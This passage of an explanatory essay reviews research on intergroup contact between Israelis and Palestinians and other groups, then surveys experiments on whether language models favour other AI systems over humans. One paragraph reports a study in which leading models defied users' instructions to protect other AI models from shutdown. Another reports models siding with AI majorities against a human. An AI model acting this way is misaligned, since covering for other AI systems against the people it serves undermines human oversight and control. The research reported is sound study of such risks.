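More intensive contact had little additional effect in Kaduna either. Within mixed classes, some students shared a laptop all term with a man of the other religion and others with a man of their own. Having a partner of the other religion did not reduce prejudice or make men share money more evenly, but it did slightly reduce discrimination in the game where they could destroy money. These comparisons suggest that a few more weeks of contact would not have been enough, but they provide little evidence about contact that lasts for years.

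Some youth sports programmes do last that long. In *Cross-Group Friends and Feeling Empowered in Intergroup Contact Programs*, Asimovic and Ditlmann (2026) surveyed 431 young people in Northern Ireland, Cyprus, Israel and South Africa. All belonged to one organization's programme, which combines mixed training with lessons in empathy and seeing things from others' point of view. How often the groups meet depends partly on security. In Northern Ireland many children train together every week, while in Israel those aged 10 to 12 train together about once a month.

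Participants who had been in the programme longer were more willing to meet the other group again and to talk to their own community about reconciliation. Two factors fully accounted for both links: whether participants had made friends in the other group, and whether they felt that its members respected their own group's abilities. This fits the evidence from longer experiments, in which hours alone made little difference.

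But the survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show that the programme created the friendships that went with these better intentions. Children who make no friends on the other side, or who feel looked down on, may leave in the first year, and then those who remain after five years would be the friendliest even if the programme had changed nobody. The two sides may also experience the same programme differently. Mousa cites a basketball project in which Jewish players became warmer toward Palestinians, while Palestinian players became less warm toward Jews.

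## Israelis and Palestinians: contact between unequal groups in a continuing conflict

Israeli and Palestinian teenagers who spend three weeks together at an American summer camp go home thinking better of each other, and some of the change remains nine months later. But they return to a conflict in which Israelis are the stronger side, and experiments suggest that the two sides benefit from different kinds of conversation. Critics of contact argue that friendly meetings can make a weaker group less inclined to demand change while the stronger group gives up nothing.

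### Three weeks in Maine

Seeds of Peace brings the teenagers to a camp in Maine, and its programme follows Allport's conditions closely. The Israeli government chooses the Israeli campers, Seeds of Peace staff choose the Palestinians, and all the families give permission. Everyone has to speak English. The campers sleep and eat in mixed groups, take on challenges that require cooperation, and discuss the conflict every day with trained adults from the region.

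*Befriending the enemy* (Schroeder and Risen, 2016) reports surveys of 279 Jewish Israeli and Palestinian campers over three summers. Most of the campers had personally experienced violence related to the conflict. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how positive and close they felt toward people on the other side, how similar they felt to them, and how much they trusted them. In later years the researchers added questions about whether campers saw the other side as fully human and, in 2012, about empathy. Because the questions changed, only scores from the same summer are comparable.

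| Campers | Before camp | Last day | 9 to 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, all | 3.46 | 4.04 | No survey |
| 2011, all | 3.79 | 4.41 | – |
| 2011, the 41 who answered the later survey | 4.00 | 4.67 | 4.26 |
| 2012, all | 4.01 | 4.68 | – |
| 2012, the 45 who answered the later survey | 4.33 | 4.85 | 4.57 |

Attitudes improved by about half a standard deviation (SD) during camp, and roughly two fifths of that gain, about 0.2 SD, remained most of a year later. The remaining gain is statistically significant only when the two years are combined. It is still a better result than those of three unpublished dissertations, cited by Schroeder and Risen, on programmes held in the Middle East. Attitudes in those programmes returned to their starting point within two months.

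Campers' ratings improved much less for the other side as a whole than for the other side's campers. On the last day, they rated the other side's campers about 5.5 on the four original questions and the other side in general between 3.7 and 4.0, no better than the middle of the scale.

Schroeder and Risen had no control group because they could not randomly select some of the accepted teenagers to stay home. Events in the region might therefore have produced part of the change or hidden some of it.

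The campers were also unusual before they arrived. In 2012 only 2% of the Israelis and 25% of the Palestinians thought lasting peace would never come, compared with 49% and 53% in national surveys a year earlier. A third already had a good relationship with someone on the other side. The campers who answered the later surveys had started out warmer toward the other side than those who did not. About 71% of the Israelis but only 37% of the Palestinians answered, so the evidence on any lasting effect among Palestinians comes from 28 teenagers.

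### One close friend

John Wallach, who founded Seeds of Peace, used to tell campers to make one friend. About six in ten did, measured by whether they named someone from the other side among the five people at camp they felt closest to. In all three years, these campers ended the summer feeling warmer toward the other side's campers. Those who felt warmer toward the other side's campers also thought better of the other side in general. Having a friend did not directly predict attitudes toward the whole group, so any effect of the friendship seems to have spread first to acquaintances at camp and then to the other side as a whole.

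Some of this may be self-selection. In two of the three years, campers who arrived with better attitudes were more likely to make such a friend.

The evidence that friendship preserves the change is less consistent. Schroeder and Risen tested three predictors of attitudes in the later survey: whether a camper had made a close friend on the other side by the end of camp, whether the camper had one at the time of the survey, and whether the camper had gained or lost one in between. Only the first predicted attitudes in 2011, and only the third did in 2012. In 2012, campers who had made a friend at camp were, if anything, slightly less positive a year later than those who had not (4.51 against 4.64). Schroeder and Risen conclude that campers should make a friend and maintain the friendship. That may be good advice, but with just over 40 people a year and three measures, a result that changes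 from one year to the next could easily be due to chance.

The measure is also unstable. Of the 50 campers who listed a close friend from the other side on the last day and answered the later survey, 18 no longer listed one. But of the 36 who had not listed one then, 17 now did, although they had been at home for most of a year. Some of them may have grown closer online or at the reunions that Seeds of Peace organizes. Others probably had trouble deciding who belonged in their top five.

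The evidence about how the friendships begin is better. *When "Enemies" Become Close* (White, Schroeder and Risen, 2020) studied 515 campers who attended between 2011 and 2017. More than half had never met anyone from the other side. Staff assigned campers to bunks, dining tables and discussion groups before knowing them, so the assignments were close to random. Two campers from the same side were about 4.5 times as likely to become close if they shared a bunk, while an Israeli and a Palestinian were almost 12 times as likely.

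White and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that two Israelis will probably get to know each other without being put in the same group, whereas an Israeli and a Palestinian may need a reason to keep talking after an awkward first conversation. Sharing a group predicted closeness between Israelis and Palestinians better than the campers' initial attitudes did. This finding is encouraging for organizers, who can decide where campers sleep even though they can't control the attitudes campers arrive with. It also contrasts with the Hungarian seating plan, which had no detectable effect on friendship. The campers had volunteered, were far from home, and talked about the conflict every day, any of which could explain why they became close more easily.

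The bunk assignments can't show how friendship affects attitudes, though. Staff spread both nationalities across the groups, so the assignments mostly determined which Palestinian an Israeli befriended, and had less influence on whether he befriended one at all. A 20-year study cited by White and colleagues found that 17.5% of Israeli and Palestinian alumni went on to work professionally for peace-building initiatives, but the camp had selected them for leadership, so it is hard to tell how much attending influenced their careers.

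### Being heard and listening

Schroeder and Risen report that an Israeli teenager, asked to describe a peaceful utopia, imagined a place without terrorism where soldiers at checkpoints wouldn't have to worry. It hadn't occurred to her that there might be no checkpoints. A Palestinian who has to pass through checkpoints would probably have thought of that first, and might want her to know it before hearing about her fears.

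Bruneau and Saxe (2012), in *The power of being heard*, tested whether the weaker side in a conflict gains more from speaking and the stronger side more from listening. They ran one experiment in Arizona, soon after the state passed a harsh immigration law, with 47 white Americans and 76 Mexican immigrants and their children. They ran another with 59 Israelis in Tel Aviv and 65 Palestinians in Ramallah, six months after an Israeli invasion of Gaza. Each conversation took 20 to 30 minutes:

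1. The participant saw a member of the other group over a video link with the sound off. This partner was working for the researchers.
2. One of the two wrote about the hardest problems facing their own people and sent the text to the other.
3. The other summarized it in their own words, without adding any opinion, and sent the summary back.

Each participant was randomly assigned to speak or listen. In the Middle East, a third group read an essay from the other side and wrote one of their own, but had no partner. The table shows the average change in attitudes toward the other group, on a 100-point scale.

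| Participants | Spoke and were heard | Listened | Read and wrote alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican immigrants | +1.5 | −4.2 | Not tested |
| White Americans | +2.9 | +6.8 | Not tested |
| Palestinians | +8.2 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Israelis | +2.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

The clearest result was among the Palestinians, who thought better of Israelis after writing about relatives killed, permits refused and hours lost at checkpoints and receiving a neutral summary from their partner. Those who wrote without a partner wrote at least as much but showed no such improvement. The change was larger among Palestinians who thought their partner had summarized them well, and was not clearly related to how likeable or empathetic the partner seemed.

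Unlike most contact experiments, this one also measured something close to empathic concern. Palestinians rated how much they agreed that an Israeli's suffering made them as sad as a Palestinian's. Among those an Israeli had listened to, the average rating rose from about 41 to 49. The increase was statistically significant when this question was combined with a second one, about seeing an Israeli grieve for a relative.

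For the Israelis, listening had the largest effect, but it was not reliably better than speaking or than reading an essay alone, so they may have benefited mainly from the information. Bruneau and Saxe suggest that a dominant group should gain from listening because powerful people spend less time imagining how things look to others and so have more to learn. They also suggest that members of a dominant group like to see themselves as moral, and listening patiently lets them do so. The weaker group may already know the stronger group's point of view fairly well. Asking Mexican immigrants to restate the troubles of white Americans made the immigrants' attitudes worse.

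But Bruneau and Saxe did not measure power, and Israelis and Palestinians differ in many other ways. They also did not test whether Palestinians would have responded as well to a sympathetic foreigner, so the listener may not have needed to be Israeli. The partners' scripts were gentler than most real arguments about the conflict, with phrases conceding that not everyone on the participant's side was to blame. One week later, no significant effect remained in either group.

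At Seeds of Peace, Israelis and Palestinians changed in much the same way, and Schroeder and Risen concluded that status was largely irrelevant there. This may be because the camp's daily discussions gave everyone a chance to speak and required everyone to listen. A programme that spent those hours only on sport might not suit both groups equally well.

### Goodwill without concessions

A friendly conversation that improves Palestinians' opinion of Israelis helps Palestinians only if Israelis then treat them better. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) tested whether a stronger group that gains a weaker group's goodwill then treats the weaker group better. They divided students into two groups and gave one control over course credits that both wanted. Before that group distributed the credits, members of the two groups talked about either what they had in common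 or their differences.

Students in the weaker group who had talked about common ground expected the stronger group to share credits more fairly. But students in the stronger group favoured their own side whether or not they had talked about common ground, according to *The Irony of Harmony*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of the research for general readers. Talking about common ground had improved the weaker group's opinion of the stronger one and drawn attention away from the inequality between them, but it had not brought the weaker group any more credits.

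An example with invented numbers shows how this can leave the weaker group worse off. Suppose the group will receive 30 credits if it says nothing and 45 if it protests, but protesting has drawbacks equivalent to losing 10, which leaves 35. If the group expects 30, it will protest. After a friendly chat, it may expect 40, see no point in protesting, and end up with 30. It has mistaken warmth for evidence of what the other side will give up. People could make the same mistake about an advanced AI more powerful than themselves.

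The students belonged to invented groups and met only briefly, so the experiment can't show how years of friendship would affect the stronger group's generosity. Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Israeli Arabs, a disadvantaged minority. Those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer tended to support social change less. This fits the laboratory result, but Israeli Arabs who are content with their position may find it easier to make Jewish friends.

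The objection applies most strongly when contact reduces prejudice, the usual measure of success, because the weaker side may then stop pressing for things the stronger side does not intend to offer. Stronger groups can change their minds about policy without meeting anyone from the other side, as Israeli voters did after receiving financial assets.

### Demands for equality in many countries

Hässler, Ullrich and colleagues (2020), in *A large-scale test of the link between intergroup contact and support for social change*, examined both halves of the objection in a survey of 12,997 people from 69 countries. They questioned members of two advantaged groups (ethnic majorities, and heterosexuals who identify with the sex recorded at their birth) and two disadvantaged groups (ethnic minorities, and sexual and gender minorities). The survey used up to eight measures of contact, such as the number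 of friends in the other group, and five of support for social change, from signing petitions to attending demonstrations.

Hässler and colleagues predicted that among advantaged groups, people with more contact would support equality more, and that among disadvantaged groups they would support it less. To guard against p-hacking, they registered these predictions and then calculated the correlation between contact and support for every combination of measures, with and without outliers and inattentive participants.

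| Group | People | Combinations tested | Significant in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majorities | 3,216 | 160 | 158 |
| Heterosexual majority | 4,898 | 160 | 149 |
| Ethnic minorities | 1,000 | 160 | 64 |
| Sexual and gender minorities | 3,883 | 120 | 86 |

Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 160. Both predictions therefore did better than chance, but the results supported the one about advantaged groups far more consistently. Their average correlations were 0.20 and 0.23, about as strong as the link between contact and lower prejudice in the 2006 meta-analysis. The low count of significant results for ethnic minorities partly reflects the smaller sample, which makes correlations harder to detect.

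In the survey, members of majorities who knew more people from the minority were more willing to support policies that would give it power, which counts against the claim that contact leaves the stronger group unmoved. But survey respondents only had to express support, whereas the students in the laboratory had to give up credits. People who favour equality may also seek out minority friends. The survey therefore doesn't show that friendly contact, whether for an hour or a year, will make anyone hand over land, money or political control.

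The part of the objection that concerns the weaker group looks less serious in the larger body of research. Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact*, pooled 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. Those with more contact perceived slightly less injustice (*r* = −0.07), took slightly less part in collective action (−0.06) and gave slightly less support to policies meant to repair inequality (−0.07). The first correlation is equivalent to about 0.14 SD. Between a quarter and just over a third of the studies found the opposite pattern. In one such study they cite, Inuit with more exposure to other Canadians perceived more discrimination against their group, perhaps because they could see what others had.

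Even the small average effect may have little to do with friendship. People who have many good experiences with the stronger group tend to have fewer bad ones, and bad experiences make people angry enough to act. A Palestinian student with several Jewish friends might skip a demonstration because his friendships have made him complacent, or because nobody has insulted him lately. When Reimer and Sengupta took negative contact into account, positive contact was no longer associated with perceived injustice, collective action or support for policies. This suggests that friendly contact itself does little to quiet a weaker group.

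The effects of contact also depend on what the stronger side says about the inequality. Shum and colleagues (2025) summarize experiments in which a friendly partner from the advantaged group openly condemned it, and contact either did not reduce people's willingness to take collective action or increased it. Hässler and colleagues found that one kind of support, willingness to work together for equality, rose with contact in both advantaged and disadvantaged groups. An Israeli camper is therefore unlikely to make her Palestinian bunkmate complacent if she tells her that the checkpoints are wrong. She might do so if she talks only about music, although the pooled evidence suggests that the risk is small.

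### Contact under threat

The Israelis and Palestinians in these studies live with the threat of violence. But a correlation between contact and lower prejudice among them, even one measured at a tense moment, cannot show that the benefits of contact can withstand a war.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 Israelis have a Palestinian friend and average 30 on a 100-point scale of prejudice, while another 100 have no such friend and average 50. Then fighting breaks out. Half of those with a friend end the friendship and their prejudice rises to 60, while nobody else changes. In a new survey, the 50 people who still have a friend average 30, and the 150 without one average about 53. The gap has grown from 20 points to about 23, so contact looks more protective than before, even though half of the people who had a friend became more prejudiced.

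Prejudice can also rise both among people who have friends in the other group and among those who don't. If the average prejudice score rose from 30 to 55 for people with such friends and from 50 to 75 for everyone else, the gap would still be 20 points. But the people with friends in the other group would now be more prejudiced than the others had been before the fighting.

To learn whether the effects of contact last through an escalation, researchers would have to question the same people before and after it, and keep those who lose touch in the contact group. They would also need a comparison group of similar people who had no such contact. Schroeder and Risen suggest using teenagers who applied to Seeds of Peace but were not accepted.

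Bruneau and Saxe showed that a conversation can improve attitudes just months after an invasion, but the improvement was gone within a week, even without a new war. Going home from the camp in Maine is less disruptive than a war, but campers return to checkpoints, visa rules and relatives who distrust the other side, and within a year they lose more than half of the improvement in their opinion of that side. Their feelings toward the other side's campers also decline, but they start much higher and stay above the midpoint of the scale.

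A former camper might keep messaging a Palestinian friend through a war, and badly want him to be safe, while becoming less sympathetic to everyone else in Gaza. The camp surveys ended in 2017, so they cannot show how often that happened after October 2023 or how many of the friendships survived.

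## How current AI systems treat humans and other AI systems

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can favour one group over another based only on a label. But experiments do not show that they consistently favour AI over humans. In some tests they treat the two alike, and in others they favour AI slightly more often.

Researchers use methods from psychology to study AI systems, but they can record only what a model writes or chooses. A model learns from human writing, which contains many examples of people siding with their own group. It can reproduce that pattern without feeling loyalty or dislike, just as it can write a kind reply without feeling empathic concern.

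### Dividing points between groups

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 64 agents, each a copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with its own role and memory. Every agent played a student at the same school and belonged to one of two arbitrary groups. On each turn, it divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns. In one version, column 1 gave the first student 18 points and the second 6, column 7 gave each 12, and column 13 gave the first 7 and the second 18.

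When both recipients came from the same group, the agents chose columns close to column 7. When the first recipient was an insider and the second an outsider, the agents shifted toward columns that favoured the insider. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, and the favouritism disappeared. The table shows the average column chosen when one recipient came from each group.

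| What the outsider loses for each point the insider gains | Other group is AI | Other group is human |
|---|---|---|
| About two points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| One point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

In the all-AI version the favouritism also grew as the agents made more decisions, whereas in the human version their choices became more even.

Wang and colleagues think the model has learned both a habit of favouring insiders and a norm of treating people fairly, and that the fairness norm takes effect only when the other party is human. Consistent with this explanation, the favouritism returned when the agents had reason to doubt that the others were human. If the explanation is right, fair treatment depends on the model recognizing that the other party is a person, which may be difficult on a website full of automated accounts.

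However, no humans took part, and the agents were playing schoolchildren. One justified a lopsided choice by writing that it wanted to support its classmate. The agents may have been acting out how pupils behave, and being told that the other group was human may simply have disrupted the role.

The agents also gave up nothing in these choices, because they could not keep any of the points they divided. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether this matters, using 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models as agents in groups with names such as Blue and Gold. When an agent had to give away all ten of its points, the label alone led most of the OpenAI models to give an insider several points more than an outsider. When the agent could also keep points, the typical gap in those models fell from about six points to about two. In GPT-4o-mini, the model that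 Wang and colleagues used, it fell from 2.7 to 1.5.

Some of the favouritism depended on one sentence in the instructions, which told agents they would receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted it, the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one side dropped from more than half to a quarter. Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no favouritism whether or not they could keep points.

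A language model can't use the points outside the game, so giving them up is a sacrifice only within it. Chen's groups also consisted entirely of AI agents. The experiment therefore can't show whether models would still treat humans and AI equally if being fair to humans meant losing something that mattered outside the game.

### Whose wrong answer a model follows

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models give more weight to an AI's opinion than to a human's. They adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people hear several others give the same wrong answer to an easy question. They tested 12 open models, which anyone can download and run, on nine tasks ranging from comparing line lengths to science questions and logic puzzles.

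1. The model answered a question alone, and the researchers continued only if it was right.
2. It then saw the same question again, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants, all invented by the researchers.
3. The researchers counted how often it switched to the wrong answer.

The models switched 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, and 17.4% of the time when labels identified all seven as AI assistants. When labels identified them as human, the rate was 11.8%, which is not significantly different from the rate without labels.

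The models followed other AI systems a little more readily than they followed humans, but they did not discount humans the way they discounted other outsiders. A Group Green majority persuaded a model assigned to Group Blue only 4.2% of the time. Humans may have been an exception because developers train models to take human input seriously. Or the models may already have treated unlabelled participants as human, in which case adding the label would change little.

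People respond to group membership far more strongly than current AI systems do. In an earlier experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, people agreed with a wrong majority 32% of the time without group labels, 58% when the majority came from their own group and 8% when it came from another group.

More worryingly, when one human gave the right answer and six AI assistants gave the wrong one, the models followed the AI majority more often than they did with no human present. In Asch's experiment, by contrast, one ally who gave the right answer cut agreement with the majority from about 32% to 5.5%. Models might likewise side with several AI reviewers who have approved a piece of work when a human reviewer then objects.

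Most of these group effects faded when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Agreement with an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7%, and labelling the majority as AI or human no longer made a significant difference. But reasoning takes more computation, and Soffer and colleagues note that businesses often limit it to save money.

Agreeing with someone is also different from caring about them. A model might agree with other AI systems because its training text describes them as good at quizzes, and still give full weight to human welfare. Each test was a single exchange with scripted answers, so the tests can't show whether the model would still favor the AI systems' answers after a long collaboration in which the humans were usually right.

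*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models stated more trust in human experts than in algorithms. But when given data on how each had performed and asked to choose between them, the models generally picked the algorithm, even though it had done worse.

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2024) reported that models also tend to prefer text that other models wrote, and warned that this could lead AI systems to discriminate against human workers. A later re-analysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable preference for a model's own writing over that of other models. A shared taste in style could explain the preference for model-written text without any loyalty to AI, but people whose job applications lose to chatbot-written ones would be harmed either way.

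### What a shared history changes

A model knows only a stranger's label. If cooperation can change how models treat outsiders, a record of good treatment should matter too. Chen tested this by giving agents invented records of ten earlier rounds, then asking them to divide ten points between an insider and an outsider, with the option of keeping some. The table shows how many more points agents gave the insider than the outsider, so a negative number means the outsider got more.

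| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Agent's own group had favoured the other group | This insider had been stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.7 | 0.9 | −5.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Most of the models copied what they saw their group do, even when that meant favouring the other group. This suggests that the favouritism was mainly conformity, since a fixed preference for their own group would not reverse so easily. GPT-6 Astra had looked impartial in live games because it opened with an even split and then saw the other agents, which ran on the same model, do the same. Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward the other group but barely copied favouritism toward its own, so a model can apparently resist copying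 some of the behaviour it observes.

The last column is closest to Hein and colleagues' experiment, in which Swiss men received costly favours from a Balkan stranger. In the test's records, groups usually favoured their own members, but this outsider had been generous to the agent. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave that outsider more than they gave the stingy insider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. Chen hid the group labels in this test. When the labels were visible, some mid-sized models slightly favoured the insider again.

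What agents learned in live games also affected how they treated strangers. In GPT-4.1-mini, ten rounds of play increased favouritism by 3.8 points between familiar partners and by 3.5 points between strangers with the same labels. In humans, contact usually improves how people treat those they have met more than how they treat the group as a whole. The agents may have generalized more easily because they knew nothing about the strangers except their labels.

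When one member of the agent's group won a prize and shared it, the agent treated the rest of the group no better. A public signal from the group had more influence. Chen had two insiders mistreat an agent while the rest of their group went along. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent's later favouritism toward its group was 2.3 points if nothing followed, 6.1 if the two apologized, and 9.3 if the rest of the group reprimanded them. Allport expected custom and authority to strengthen the effects of contact between people, and these agents also seem to respond strongly to signs of what a group approves of.

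An AI agent might therefore copy how the agents around it treat people, whether they treat them well or exploit them. This is only an inference, because Chen's agents never dealt with humans.

Evidence from outside these point-sharing games also suggests that a cooperative past matters. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz report that leading models defied users' instructions in order to protect other AI models from shutdown. The models protected even uncooperative ones, but did so more when the other model had been cooperative. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, the researchers suggest that the models may be copying human behaviour or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A general aversion should protect people too, but loyalty to other AI systems might put people at risk.

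### Fixed and changing partners

People cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again. Economists often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses a version in which each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 4 points.

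Suppose a player's partner will cooperate until the player betrays him, and then never again. Betrayal gains the player one extra point now but loses him two points in every later round. If he meets a new partner each round, he gains the extra point and loses nothing later. A selfish player therefore has a reason to cooperate with a fixed partner that he doesn't have with a stranger.

In the human experiment that Gao and Raffo used for comparison, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners changed. A lasting relationship therefore affected behaviour, but the effect could come entirely from exchange mutualism, with no growth in concern for the partner.

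Most of the five small open models that Gao and Raffo tested did not cooperate more with a fixed partner than with changing ones. Gemma showed the largest gain, cooperating 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones. Qwen always cooperated in both conditions, so it had no room to improve. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi's rate rising from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones.

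These figures are weak evidence about whether AI systems can form working relationships. Each model had instructions to act as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, and to maximize its own points. Its partners were AI agents. In the changing-partner condition, these partners had no memory, so the two conditions differed in more than the length of the relationship.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared 12 open models with published results from several human experiments. In one game, four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool gives each player 0.4 points, so the group gains from each contribution, but the contributor gets back less than they put in.

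People typically start the game by contributing about half their points, then give less as they adjust to one another, falling to about 15% by the tenth round. Eight of the 11 models with complete results matched people in the first round, but none matched them in the last. Seven of the 11 contributed more at the end than at the start, three had not changed, and one contributed less.

### How much small models can tell us

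Small open models are cheap to test and easy for other researchers to check, but details that should not matter can change their behaviour. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two actions in the instructions, keeping the words and payoffs the same, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Someone who tested only one order might have called that model generous or selfish, depending on which order they used.

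AI models also often fail to respond to what is at stake. In one bargaining game, a player who refused an offer received 40 points, so any lower offer was worth refusing. Only one of the 12 models consistently refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. The others may have been repeating material about similar experiments from their training data, or hardly taking the payoffs into account.

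Chen found a similar weakness in the smaller commercial models. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the effect of shared history in GPT-4.1-mini, but the effect persisted in the nine stronger models under every rewording. So if a model small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card fails to value a lasting partner, that is weak evidence of how a leading system would behave.

Most of these experiments also lack real human partners, though including them is possible. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemma games against either GPT-5.2 or another person. The study mainly tested how conversation affects cooperation. To find out whether working with people changes how a model treats them, researchers would also need to compare its choices before and after the collaboration, including choices about people it had never interacted with.

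### An early attempt at simulated contact

Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) tried to apply contact theory directly to language models in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*. They asked three models questions such as whether the user should collaborate with deaf students on a project. Some prompts first described good experiences with deaf classmates, and others described bad ones. The researchers counted an answer as biased if it advised against contact.

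On yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, gave biased answers 27.5% of the time when the prompt described no experience with the group, 18.8% when it described a good one and 38% when it described a bad one. The pattern resembles the effects of positive and negative contact in people. But the model had no contact with anyone, and a user who says his classmates are distracting gives it a reason to advise against working with them. When the researchers instead asked what was "likely" or "unlikely", about half of LLaMA 2's answers counted as biased, whichever description the prompt contained.

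Raj and colleagues then trained LLaMA 2 on examples with unbiased answers. After training on the likely-or-unlikely questions, the model gave biased answers to only about 2% of the yes-or-no questions. On a separate test of social stereotypes, its accuracy rose from 36% to between 39% and 44%, depending on the training examples. The results show that developers can change a model's answers about human groups, and that some of the change carries over to unfamiliar questions. They provide little evidence about whether contact itself would do the same, because the training supplied the desired answers.

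### Stated concern for animals

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models treat animals as deserving concern. It gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treated animals as mattering less because of their species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but called only 34% morally wrong.

The models' judgements broadly followed Western custom. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur but only 28% of those about meat. In a smaller test, the researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models complied with 59% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins.

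Jotautaitė and colleagues speculate that the models express more concern for dogs than for farm animals because they learned from human text and from training that focuses on human preferences. If so, the models' stated concern reflects which animals people already protect. Farm animals supply people with food, but this has not led people to protect them as they protect dogs.

Comparisons between AI models and people give mixed results. Every model tested scored as less speciesist than the average American on a standard questionnaire, though the questionnaire may have been in some models' training data. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities and only one could receive a life-saving medicine, the models showed no preference, whereas people favoured the human. But when choosing between boats carrying humans and boats carrying dogs or pigs, the models nearly always saved one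 human over as many as 100 animals, a stronger preference for humans than adults or children showed.

Newer models did not consistently express wider concern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called 30% of the speciesist statements wrong, while its successors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, called 19% and 21% wrong.

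## Could lasting cooperation make an AI care about humans?

In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that machines would one day surpass people, who would then be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He still expected people to live comfortably. Machines would depend on people to build, feed and repair them, so he thought it "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly."

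Butler thought machines would need people only until they could reproduce themselves, which seemed to him a remote prospect. He did not trust his guess very far, since he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. He used the argument again in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), presenting it as a temptation that might lead people to accept being ruled.

Cooperation might lead an AI to treat people well by three routes:

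1. Incentive: good treatment pays, because the AI needs something that people supply.
2. Selection or training: people keep, copy and reinforce the systems that cooperate, so helpful behaviour becomes more common.
3. Learning: dealing with people changes what a particular AI values.

Butler relied on incentives alone, which would not make an AI care about people. Selection, training and learning could in principle produce an AI that values human welfare for its own sake.

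### A human precedent

People may have come to care about their partners because they needed one another. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, call this the interdependence hypothesis. They start from the stag hunt, a standard situation in game theory. Each of two hunters can catch a hare alone. A stag is worth far more, but they can catch one only if both give up their hares and hunt together. Tomasello and colleagues think early humans, perhaps 800,000 years ago, came to depend on food they could get only with partners. A hunter whose partner was injured might then go hungry.

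Under these conditions, natural selection favours helping a partner when

*s* × *B* > *C*

Here *B* is the benefit of the help, *C* is its cost to the helper, and *s* is the helper's stake in the partner, or how much he gains from the partner being alive and well. Suppose that mending a partner's spear is worth 10 and costs the helper 3. A stake of 0.4 makes this worthwhile, since 0.4 × 10 = 4, but a stake of 0.2 does not. The partner only has to keep hunting, which he wants to do anyway, and doesn't have to return the favour.

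Hunters could also choose their partners and avoid anyone who hogged the meat. Tomasello and colleagues argue that nobody could fake being a good partner in front of people who hunted beside him.

Their evidence comes mostly from comparing children with chimpanzees. In one experiment, two chimpanzees had to pull a board together to reach food. They often succeeded when each had its own pile of food, but cooperation broke down when there was a single pile, because the dominant animal tended to take it all. Three-year-old children cooperated readily in both cases. In another experiment, children shared more equally after working together than after working side by side, while chimpanzees shared little, and no more after working together. Children as young as 14 months also help adults outside any joint task, for example when an adult can't reach an object.

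If the hypothesis is right, a motive that evolved because partners were useful can operate even when they aren't. For example, a toddler who picks up a pen for a stranger isn't calculating how she might benefit from helping him. This is the best precedent for hoping that long cooperation could make an AI care about people.

Studies of living children and apes, however, cannot show what happened hundreds of thousands of years ago. On a rival account, human cooperation began with infants who had to win care from several adults. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) try to reconcile this with their own account in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*. Concern for partners also had limits. Tomasello and colleagues argue that as groups grew and competed, people extended their feeling for hunting partners to their whole group and became strongly biased in its favour. Early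 hunters were also roughly equal in strength and needed each other for a very long time, and people may not be able to count on either condition with AI.

### How much an AI would have to need people

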